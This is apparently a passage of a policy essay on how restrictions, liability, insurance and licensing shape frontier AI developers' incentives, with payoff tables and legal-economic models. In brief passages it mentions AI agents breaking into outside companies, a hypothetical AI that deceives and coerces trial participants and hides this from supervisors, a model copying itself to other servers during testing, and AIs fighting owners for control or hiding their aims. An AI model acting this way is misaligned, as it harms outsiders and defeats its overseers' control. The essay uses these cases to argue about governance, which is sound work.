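| Who trains | No restriction | Both restricted | Only A restricted |
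|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 / 2 | −1 / −1 | −4 / 5.4 |
| Only A | 5.4 / 0 | −1 / 3 | −1 / 3 |
| Only B | 0 / 5.4 | 3 / −1 | 0 / 5.4 |
| Neither | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Without a restriction, A does better by training whether or not B trains, and the same is true of B. So both train and make $2 billion each, although each would have made $3 billion if both had held back. A mutual promise to hold back would be fragile, because either developer could gain $2.4 billion by breaking it.

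If both developers are restricted, training leaves each $4 billion worse off than holding back, so neither trains. Each also makes $1 billion more than it would in open competition, which gives developers a selfish reason to ask for industry-wide rules. Their customers get no new model and less price competition.

If the restriction covers only A, it deters A from training the model, but B still trains it and makes $5.4 billion instead of $2 billion.

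The June directive covered only Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and the order affected none of the competing models Amazon sells through its Bedrock service, according to the newsletter essay *Investor and Informant*. But within two weeks, officials also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, to limit GPT-5.6.

Competition also seems to weaken a developer's wish to slow down. In September 2026, a week after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Astra already had about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. Some investors were unworried, because large companies are slow to change suppliers.

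If those investors are right, the table overstates how much a developer loses by falling behind. Suppose A could keep $2.5 billion in sales of its older models while B sold a better one. A would then hold back if it expected B to train, since competing would earn it only $2 billion. But one of the two would still train, because being the only developer with the new model is worth $5.4 billion.

The table also leaves out internal use. If using a new model internally were worth more than $4 billion to each developer, both would train one even under a restriction that covered them both.

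### When everyone shares the danger

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a disaster won't by itself slow a race if the disaster would hurt every competitor equally. Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people can.

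Deploying costs K, and a safe AGI is worth V. The leader, who deploys first, gets most of that value, and the follower gets a share S. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D. The expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − K

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A rival choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it, and prefers to lead once V exceeds:

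K / [(1 − 2S)π]

For example, suppose K is $8 billion, D is $100 billion, π is 80%, and the winner takes everything (S = 0). Each rival will try to deploy first once the AGI is worth $10 billion. But with the risk of disaster included, the leader breaks even only if the AGI is worth $35 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

If the AGI is worth $20 billion, the leader can expect to lose $12 billion and the follower $20 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Doubling D to $200 billion raises these losses to $32 billion and $40 billion. Leading is still $8 billion better than following, so the greater danger deters neither of them and only widens the suicide region, which now runs from $10 billion to $60 billion.

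Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike avoids the war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In the AGI race, a rival that holds back suffers the disaster anyway.

The pressure to deploy is even stronger if each rival thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With D at $100 billion, deploying first would, by its own estimates, reduce expected damage by $10 billion, which is more than the $8 billion cost. It would therefore deploy first even if the AGI had no commercial value. A developer that thinks its rival is safer has less reason to deploy first, but few developers seem to think so.

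### Liability and shared prizes

Tan's main remedy is a liability that only the leader pays if its AGI is unsafe. The liability doesn't cancel out because the follower doesn't pay it. A planner who cared about both rivals would count the disaster twice and deploy only at a value of $60 billion or more. To make the leader wait for that value, the liability must be at least 2D, which is $200 billion in the example. A $100 billion liability would raise the trigger to $35 billion, the original upper edge of the suicide region.

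In practice, Tan would make the developer set the money aside before deployment. The developer would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This rule is harsher than the liability in the equations, which the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of just $40 billion would make it wait for a value of $60 billion. Most developers couldn't set aside that much, and Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still narrow the suicide region.

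The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that redistributes profits. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower a share of about 42% would remove the suicide region, because coming second would be good enough that neither rival needed to rush.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one rival waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If waiting made the other rival wait too, a developer facing an expected loss of $12 billion would compare it with zero and hold back. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND, an American research institute, in 2025. In that model, the rivals choose before the race starts, and both can hold back if the cost of disaster is greater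 than the advantage of being first.

The low trigger of $10 billion depends on the winner taking everything, but AI companies don't compete that way today. The Straits Times reports that in July Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. If the follower got 38% of the prize, roughly OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue, the trigger would rise to about $42 billion and the suicide region would narrow from $25 billion to about $15 billion. Tan expects AGI to be much more lopsided, because the first country to have it could dominate all the others.

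Tan's assumption of two rivals matters less, because the shared loss would also cancel between any two members of a larger group. The results also don't depend on how AGI's value changes over time. Tan compares the payoffs at a single moment, so he doesn't work out how long a rival should wait.

In the model, a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction, because OpenAI paused some development after the Hugging Face break-in, though only for two weeks. The developer responsible for an incident like that loses customers and goodwill, while its rivals keep theirs, so the incident works a little like private liability.

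Governments may be able to make both rivals wait. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating in this model, but a state tempted to cheat to be first is deterred only if it also expects to be caught. A government that doesn't know what its own developers are doing can't prove they are complying. Detection also becomes less useful as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish cheating. Domestic rules such as inspections and registers of computing capacity could therefore help an international restriction work, if governments introduced them early enough.

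### Where users go when access becomes harder

A restriction may also cause the strongest models to spread uncontrolled if it changes where users get their AI. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, which it can't. Policy changes how attractive each channel is relative to the other. It may move users into governed channels as intended, have little effect, or increase uncontrolled spread.

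Suppose 800 companies use a monitored service and 200 run open weights on their own computers. A rule that makes open weights more expensive will move some of the 200 to the monitored service. A rule that raises both costs equally gives few companies a reason to switch. But if a rule raises only the cost of the monitored service, and 200 of its customers move to open weights, uncontrolled use doubles.

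A restriction on a hosted frontier model is a rule of this last kind, and how badly it backfires depends on what else users can get. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers could switch to a slightly weaker model that Anthropic still monitored. Restricting every strong hosted model would remove that option and push many more customers towards open weights.

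Who can find a substitute matters as much as how many people can. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that spies and organised criminals can steal a model's weights or buy access through a middleman, while a small hospital's security team probably can't. In his baseline, he assumes that such attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years.

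With those averages, after a year of restriction an attacker of this kind has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model then would therefore help defenders more than these attackers, if both groups found it equally useful. But it would help opportunistic attackers most, since they have little skill or money and almost no other way to get such a model. The case for release depends on how much damage they could do. Commey chose the averages for illustration, so they can't be used to decide whether to release any real model.

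Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when it asked frontier models to help analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company finished the work on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

### Would Chinese developers fill the gap?

The best-known story about restriction helping China also involves GLM-5.2. The Beijing developer Zhipu launched it one day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the rise in Zhipu's shares showed that the market "immediately understood the opening". The shares closed up 33% on the Monday after the launch, although investors were presumably reacting to the new model as well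 as to the withdrawal of Fable 5.

The shutdown seems to have had little to do with the wider shift to Chinese models, judging by usage figures. These models took a lasting lead on OpenRouter around 19 March, almost three months before the directive, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. Their share reached nearly two thirds in July, when Fable 5 was back on sale. In the week ending 22 November it was about 53% (111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, because many companies buy directly from developers.

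Price is a better explanation. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Customers who still pay the higher price presumably want the better model, so a long restriction could cause far more of them to switch than the 19-day restriction in June did.

In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that Chinese models lagged by about eight months across several fields. The Manhattan Institute cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

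Followers can usually reach a given level of capability for much less than the leader spent. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Falling costs also let the biggest spenders build more capable models with the same money, so the leader moves ahead while followers reach its earlier level.

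Some of the saving also depends on the leader's work. The cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, partly because knowledge spreads (Sytsma, 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*). Followers can also distil the leader's model. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot did this with Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

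Restricting the leading developer can therefore slow its followers as well as send them customers. *Investor and Informant* argues that the June directive cut Chinese developers off from their main source of training material just as Claude became most capable. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone, such as making distillation more expensive, are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Keeping a model from general release gives followers far fewer answers to copy, though a determined follower might still get some through an approved customer.

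If a restriction deterred every leading American developer from training, followers would have no new model to copy or demonstration to learn from. The delay would then probably be longer than today's gap of four to eight months, because Chinese developers would have to fund the original research themselves. But they would also have more reason to fund it, since the first to succeed would face no American competitor. If only one American developer were deterred, another would probably build such a model before any Chinese company did.

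Developers could also try to escape a restriction by moving abroad, but that wouldn't help against a rule on sales, which applies to foreign and domestic sellers alike. To avoid the rule, a company would have to give up the market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri (2025), cites a 2023 threat by OpenAI's chief executive to leave the EU. OpenAI still sells there. A national ban on training would be easier to escape in principle, but a company with decades-long computing contracts can't quickly move its data centres, and export controls could stop it from taking the technology abroad.

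### Does a country have to deregulate to win?

Many politicians conclude from this rivalry that safety rules are dispensable. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, though it never became law. The underlying argument is that the country that gets the strongest AI first will be safer, and rules slow its developers down, so each rule makes the country less safe.

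Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it. It makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers, and being ahead makes a country more secure. On the first point, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On the third, he thinks deregulation damages security because it removes safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which threaten the leading country too. If every country deregulates in response to the others, all of them become more exposed to these threats.

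Others support parts of this reply. RAND suggested in July 2026 that countries that manage AI risks well could overtake an early leader that suffers costly accidents. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, though it also warns against regulating too much in the short term.

One objection is that even a short lead may be valuable. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead because it would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more influence in negotiations. A lead of a few months also matters more when progress speeds up. If models now improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, six months covers as much progress as a year used to. Fist and colleagues still recommend new oversight of automated AI research,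 as long as it doesn't put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

Another objection draws on Abiri's own evidence. If capabilities spread within months, a country gains little lasting safety by restricting its own models, just as it gains little lasting advantage by racing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues on similar grounds that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and have serious unintended consequences, and should let defensive tools spread widely. The objection is strong against a long national ban on release but weaker against safety tests or incident reports, which can prevent accidents at home whatever foreign developers do.

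Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow innovation also comes mostly from rules that let companies keep selling. He points out that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry and credits them with creating Tesla and BYD. But a carmaker that meets an emissions standard can sell its best car to anyone. A developer whose best model is kept off general release loses that option even if it follows every rule, which helps its foreign rivals much more than an emissions standard helps a carmaker's.

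## How would liability for harm change the incentive?

Under liability, a developer can train and sell any model it likes but may have to pay if the model harms someone. A developer that expects large payments has a reason to make its models safer, and may decide that some are not worth training. Negligence and strict liability affect these two decisions differently, because a developer pays only if it was careless under negligence, but pays however careful it was under strict liability.

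### Safer training or less training

The economist Steven Shavell explained the difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using drivers who may hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway, so he drives carefully but still takes trips on a whim. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident, so he drives carefully and also gives up trips that he values at less than the damage he can expect to cause. In Shavell's terms, negligence mainly improves the level of care, which is how carefully people do something, while strict liability also reduces the level of activity, which is how much they do it.

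For a frontier developer, care includes safety tests, secure test environments and safeguards against misuse. Activity includes training another model, making it more capable or running more copies of it.

Let B be what a developer would earn from a model after every cost except safety, x the cost of reasonable precautions, and H the expected harm to outsiders that remains after those precautions. A careful developer trains the model under negligence if B is greater than x, but under strict liability only if B is greater than x + H. As an invented example, suppose B is $3 billion, x is $1 billion, and the precautions reduce expected harm from $10 billion to $4 billion. The developer would train the model under negligence but not under strict liability, because x + H is $5 billion.

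| Rule | Return with precautions | Return without precautions | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2 billion profit | $3 billion profit | Trains without precautions |
| Negligence | $2 billion profit | $7 billion loss | Trains with precautions |
| Strict liability | $2 billion loss | $7 billion loss | Does not train |

Under negligence, the developer trains the model even though the expected harm to outsiders is twice its own gain. If the precautions instead reduced expected harm to $500 million, the developer would take them and train the model under either rule, and it would still make $1.5 billion under strict liability.

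The example leaves out benefits to people who never pay the developer. If those came to $6 billion, strict liability would prevent a project that was worth building. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still charge developers for the harm. That is right in principle, but a government would struggle to estimate in advance what a general-purpose model will be worth to outsiders.

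A court also has less to determine under strict liability. As Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), it needs to measure only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also decide what care was reasonable and whether the defendant took it. The negligence standard therefore leaves out precautions that a court can't observe, which could easily include a developer's decision to spend another month investigating a strange test result.

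Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Under negligence, developers only need to follow existing safety practices, but under strict liability they gain from inventing better ones. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said he wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait six months for better tools. Strict liability might therefore delay some models without stopping them.

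Liability matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product anyway. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the businesses get part of the benefit. Making the supplier liable changes little in this model, presumably because the companies can pass the cost to one another when they negotiate the access fee. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors, and liability can add the most when a model harms outsiders such as Hugging Face, because they have no fee to negotiate.

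American courts mostly apply negligence. They reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs in this category. Development is certainly uncommon, since only a handful of American companies can afford it, but a judge who looked at the use of AI instead might consider the activity common. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon.

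### Harm that the developer cannot pay for

Strict liability gives a developer the right incentive only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. As Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose at most $100 million.

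If a frontier model has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, the expected cost to society is $2 billion. A developer with $200 billion to lose would expect to pay only 0.1% of that, or $200 million.

This gap makes developers accept much greater risks. If a model would earn $5.4 billion in profit before any liability, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would give it up once the chance of disaster passed 0.27%. A developer with only $200 billion to lose would continue until the chance reached 2.7%, when the expected harm to society would be $54 billion.

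The gap weakens the incentive to take care, too. A safety measure that halves the 0.1% risk is worth $1 billion to society but saves the developer only $100 million. If the measure costs $150 million, the developer will not pay for it under strict liability. It probably would pay under negligence, as long as courts regarded the measure as part of reasonable care, because spending $150 million would remove the whole expected liability of $200 million. Shavell found that this holds generally, so strict liability may produce less care than negligence when the possible harm exceeds a firm's wealth.

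A figure of $200 billion is in the same range as Anthropic's cash after its share sale. Shareholders of such a company could lose more than its cash, because bankruptcy would also wipe out their stake in the business. But a trillion-dollar accident would probably destroy much of the business's value even if nobody sued, so the threat of a lawsuit might add little deterrence. If an accident killed everyone or brought down the legal system, there would be no lawsuit.

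### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil proposes to collect the missing money after smaller accidents. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, whenever an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

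An award of $2 billion covers the whole expected harm only if a related smaller accident is certain to happen and reach court. The less likely that is, the larger the award has to be. In the earlier example, the developer leaves $1.8 billion of expected harm out of its calculation. If the chance of a smaller accident leading to an award is 1%, the award must be $180 billion to make up the difference, which the developer can pay because it has $200 billion. If the chance is 0.5%, the award must be $360 billion, which is more than the developer has. It would then expect to pay at most 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion, and $800 million would still be missing. With these numbers, the proposal makes up the whole difference only if the chance is at least 0.9%.

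The proposal therefore depends on dangerous systems failing fairly often in small ways first. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that they do, since four companies' models attacked outsiders and did little damage. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely. An AI that hid its aims until it could succeed would give no warning.

He also sees a danger that developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. On AXRP he suggested setting the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses, so the scheme would need compulsory incident reports like those in California's SB 53.

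American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. But the Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victims' losses, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the loss. A legislature can't remove that limit by statute.

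Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If the jury in the drug case had settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on an estimate like this, and that a jury will at least know how the system failed. He thinks individual awards can be quite inaccurate as long as they are about right on average. Getting the average right would be hard, though, when experts disagree so widely about the risk.

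The economist Robin Hanson's proposal in *Foom Liability* avoids asking a jury for a probability. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, and wanted a rule that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. Developers would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would pay damages of

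D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

Here H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that legislators would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
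- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

If H and M are both $10 million and F is 3, an accident with none of these signs costs $20 million. Three signs raise the bill to $540 million, and all eight raise it to about $131 billion. Because M is above zero, a close call is expensive even if it does almost no damage. The formula is easier to apply than Weil's, but it doesn't tie the bill to the actual risk, so F could easily be far too high or too low. Since each sign triples the bill in this example, lawyers would fight hard over whether an AI had intended to deceive anyone.

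Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone, said he could see such a rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. Some readers objected that the law punishes harm and not risk, so nobody could sue over a near miss. Hanson's scheme does require a victim, though the injury can be slight, and it only increases what the developer then owes.

In a longer reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, one writer favoured making the most ambitious developers insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The writer guessed that this would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, and gave a 55% chance to a leaky ban, in which developers would postpone risky training but others would find ways round the rule. The writer also guessed that there was a 20% chance that developers would carry on regardless and only a 5% chance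 of an important gain in safety, but still thought the idea worth trying.

### When compulsory insurance helps

Liability does little to deter a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. Compulsory insurance would add a second opinion from an insurer, which loses money if the developer is wrong. The developer would also start paying for the risk immediately through its premiums, instead of only after an accident.

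Firms that can't pay for the harm they might do seldom buy full insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would never have to pay. But a law can require insurance. In an example from Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so without insurance he expects to pay $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, his premium is $5,000, and he is more likely to give up an activity that isn't worth the risk.

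Whether insurance also makes him more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe his precautions. If it can, it will reduce his premium when he takes more of them. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points then saves him $500, compared with $100 if he had no insurance. If the insurer can't observe his precautions, it still covers the harm his carelessness causes, so he may take less care than he would without insurance. Shavell finds that requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets may then be better than requiring insurance, because it doesn't weaken their incentive to take care.

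These results suggest that ordinary insurance would strengthen the incentive to be careful mainly for small AI developers. Weil said in 2024 that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. With a 0.1% risk of a much larger disaster, an uninsured developer worth $1 billion would expect to pay $1 million, but a $10 billion policy would cost it about $10 million. For a developer with $200 billion, the same policy would raise the expected cost only from $200 million to about $210 million. The policy could also make the larger developer less careful about smaller accidents if the insurer monitored it badly.

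Much larger policies may not exist. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

Insurance protects firms from the cost of their mistakes, but Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it can still reduce harm if two conditions hold. The first is that something is already distorting the firm's decisions. Trout finds several distortions in frontier AI, including harms larger than a firm's assets, a race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that each company would like another to pay for. The second is that insurers can reduce these distortions. They can inspect a firm, set premiums by its risk, refuse to cover it, or fund safety research themselves, as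 American car insurers did when they set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, or reduced safety to a box-ticking exercise.

Trout therefore expects little from a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks at a few large developers, through a single specialised insurer. Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on checks. Trout would also bar a developer from using an insurer it owns outright, since it would only be paying premiums to itself. He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

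Such a mutual would still be too small for the worst cases. If five developers each pledged $200 billion, they could cover only half of a $2 trillion disaster, and no sensible company would pledge that much because it would be nearly everything it had.

Weil would require developers to have insurance before deploying a model. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer nor raise enough capital of its own couldn't deploy. If no insurer offered the policy, the strongest models would be restricted by default, and insurers would be making that decision instead of officials. But a catastrophic accident could happen before deployment. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. To cover that, the requirement would have to apply before testing began.

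### What the law says now

Developers can already be sued in the United States for harm their models cause. The policy analyst Dean Ball points out in *Be It Enacted* that ordinary court-made law applies to AI more fully than it has to internet services, which Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields from many claims. A California law also stops developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to Athrappully.

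It is less clear who pays when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil explained on AXRP that in most states a victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, which must then recover the others' shares. A large developer is the obvious target because it has the most money.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing this exposure with a safe harbour, which protects companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would not be liable in tort, the part of the law that lets people sue over harm outside a contract, when customers misused their models. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball warns that heavy tort liability could halt innovation in software,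 and notes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts all received exemptions.

A safe harbour would affect a developer much as a negligence rule does. A developer that met the standard would owe nothing for the remaining harm from misuse, so it would not count that harm when deciding whether to train another model. The standard might still be higher or clearer than the one a court would apply. Ball's version covers only misuse by customers, so it would not protect a developer whose own agents broke into another company.

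Congress could also override state liability law. Opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House passed in 2025 argued in *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that its wording would stop injured people from suing over fraud or wrongful death. After the ban failed, the Institute for Law & AI judged that a new attempt would need several Democratic votes in the Senate and would most likely fail too. The Democrats' gains in November make passage even less likely. A safety law could also weaken liability by accident, because judges sometimes decide that new regulations have replaced the right to sue. Legislators can prevent this by including a clause that preserves that right.

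The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had caused their harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims must therefore rely mainly on national law and on the EU's rules for defective products. The revised version of those rules treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

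Some plaintiffs want a court to stop developers, not just make them pay. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their suit relies on California's unfair competition law, and they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

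States have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued the company in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

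If a judge granted the order the non-profits want, five of the leading American developers would face a restriction on training itself. A developer that expects to pay damages can still train a model if it is profitable enough, but it could not ignore such an order, however profitable the model.

### Liability, regulation or both?

The best argument for relying on liability is that it doesn't require the government to know how to make a model safe. A regulator has to specify precautions, and will make some too strict and others too lax. A developer that must pay for harm can look for the cheapest effective precautions, and it usually knows more about its models than officials do. In another post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that liability can also work while experts disagree about how large the risks are.

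Even Weil would not rely on liability alone. A foreign developer may be beyond the reach of American courts, and he doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's judgments. Courts also don't count harm that a developer causes too indirectly. If Meta published a model's weights, Chinese developers learned from them, and OpenAI rushed out a dangerous model in response, nobody could hold Meta liable. Tan calculated how much liability would stop a race, and no developer could pay it.

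Regulation can stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone, even if its developer has little money and there hasn't been a run of small accidents first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They worry that courts change the law too slowly, and that an irrational developer may go ahead despite the threat of lawsuits. Supporters of regulation alone could add that a developer that obeys the rules deserves to know that a jury won't later bankrupt it, but a developer that is safe from lawsuits has little reason to do more than the rules require, and rules for a technology this new will miss some risks.

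Liability should work fairly well for accidents that a developer can pay for, such as a break-in at another company. For harm in the trillions of dollars, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent, and punitive damages and insurance make up only part of the difference, so some other measure has to take effect before the accident.

Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In passages of his November essay that thezvi quotes, he writes that regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing tort liability, and that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. He also rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. He would keep the present standard, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. A developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for any harm its models still caused, so his proposal would give developers a reason to train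 more carefully but hardly any reason to train less.

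## How would a licence requirement change the incentive?

A licence requirement lets officials stop a project before it can cause an accident, whereas liability makes the developer pay after one. A developer that expects to need a licence must estimate how likely a refusal is, how long the decision will take, and how much money it will have spent by then. These estimates depend heavily on whether the licence covers training, release or the company as a whole.

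### Licences to train, to release and to operate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a licence to train could develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for each run, as they already do for rocket launches. They might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plants need. The paper also describes a licence to release, under which a regulator could approve a finished model or demand more tests, safeguards or retraining.

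A licence for the company would cover all its frontier work, much as a banking licence covers a bank's whole business.

| Licence | What the regulator can know | What the developer has already spent | What it mainly deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Forecasts, security plans and results from earlier models | Little beyond planning and reserved computing capacity | Runs that nobody can show to be safe in advance |
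| To release | Test results from the finished model | Nearly the whole cost of training | Expensive models that may fail the tests and have little internal use |
| For the company | Its record, security and procedures | The cost of qualifying | Small entrants, and projects that could cost an established firm its licence |

The invented model costs $5 billion to train, earns $10.4 billion over 26 weeks and has no value in internal use. If a developer needs a licence to release it, and a refused model earns nothing, the developer will train it only if it puts the chance of refusal below about 52%. If the developer instead needs a licence to train, which costs $200 million to apply for and also guarantees release, it will apply unless it puts the chance of refusal above about 96%, because a refusal would lose it only the $200 million.

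A licence to train therefore discourages fewer developers from trying, but it stops the refused projects completely. Under a licence to release, the refused model already exists, and the developer may be free to use it internally. That would be true, for example, if the law defined "deploy" as the proposed FRONTIER Act does, as making a model available to a third party (Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

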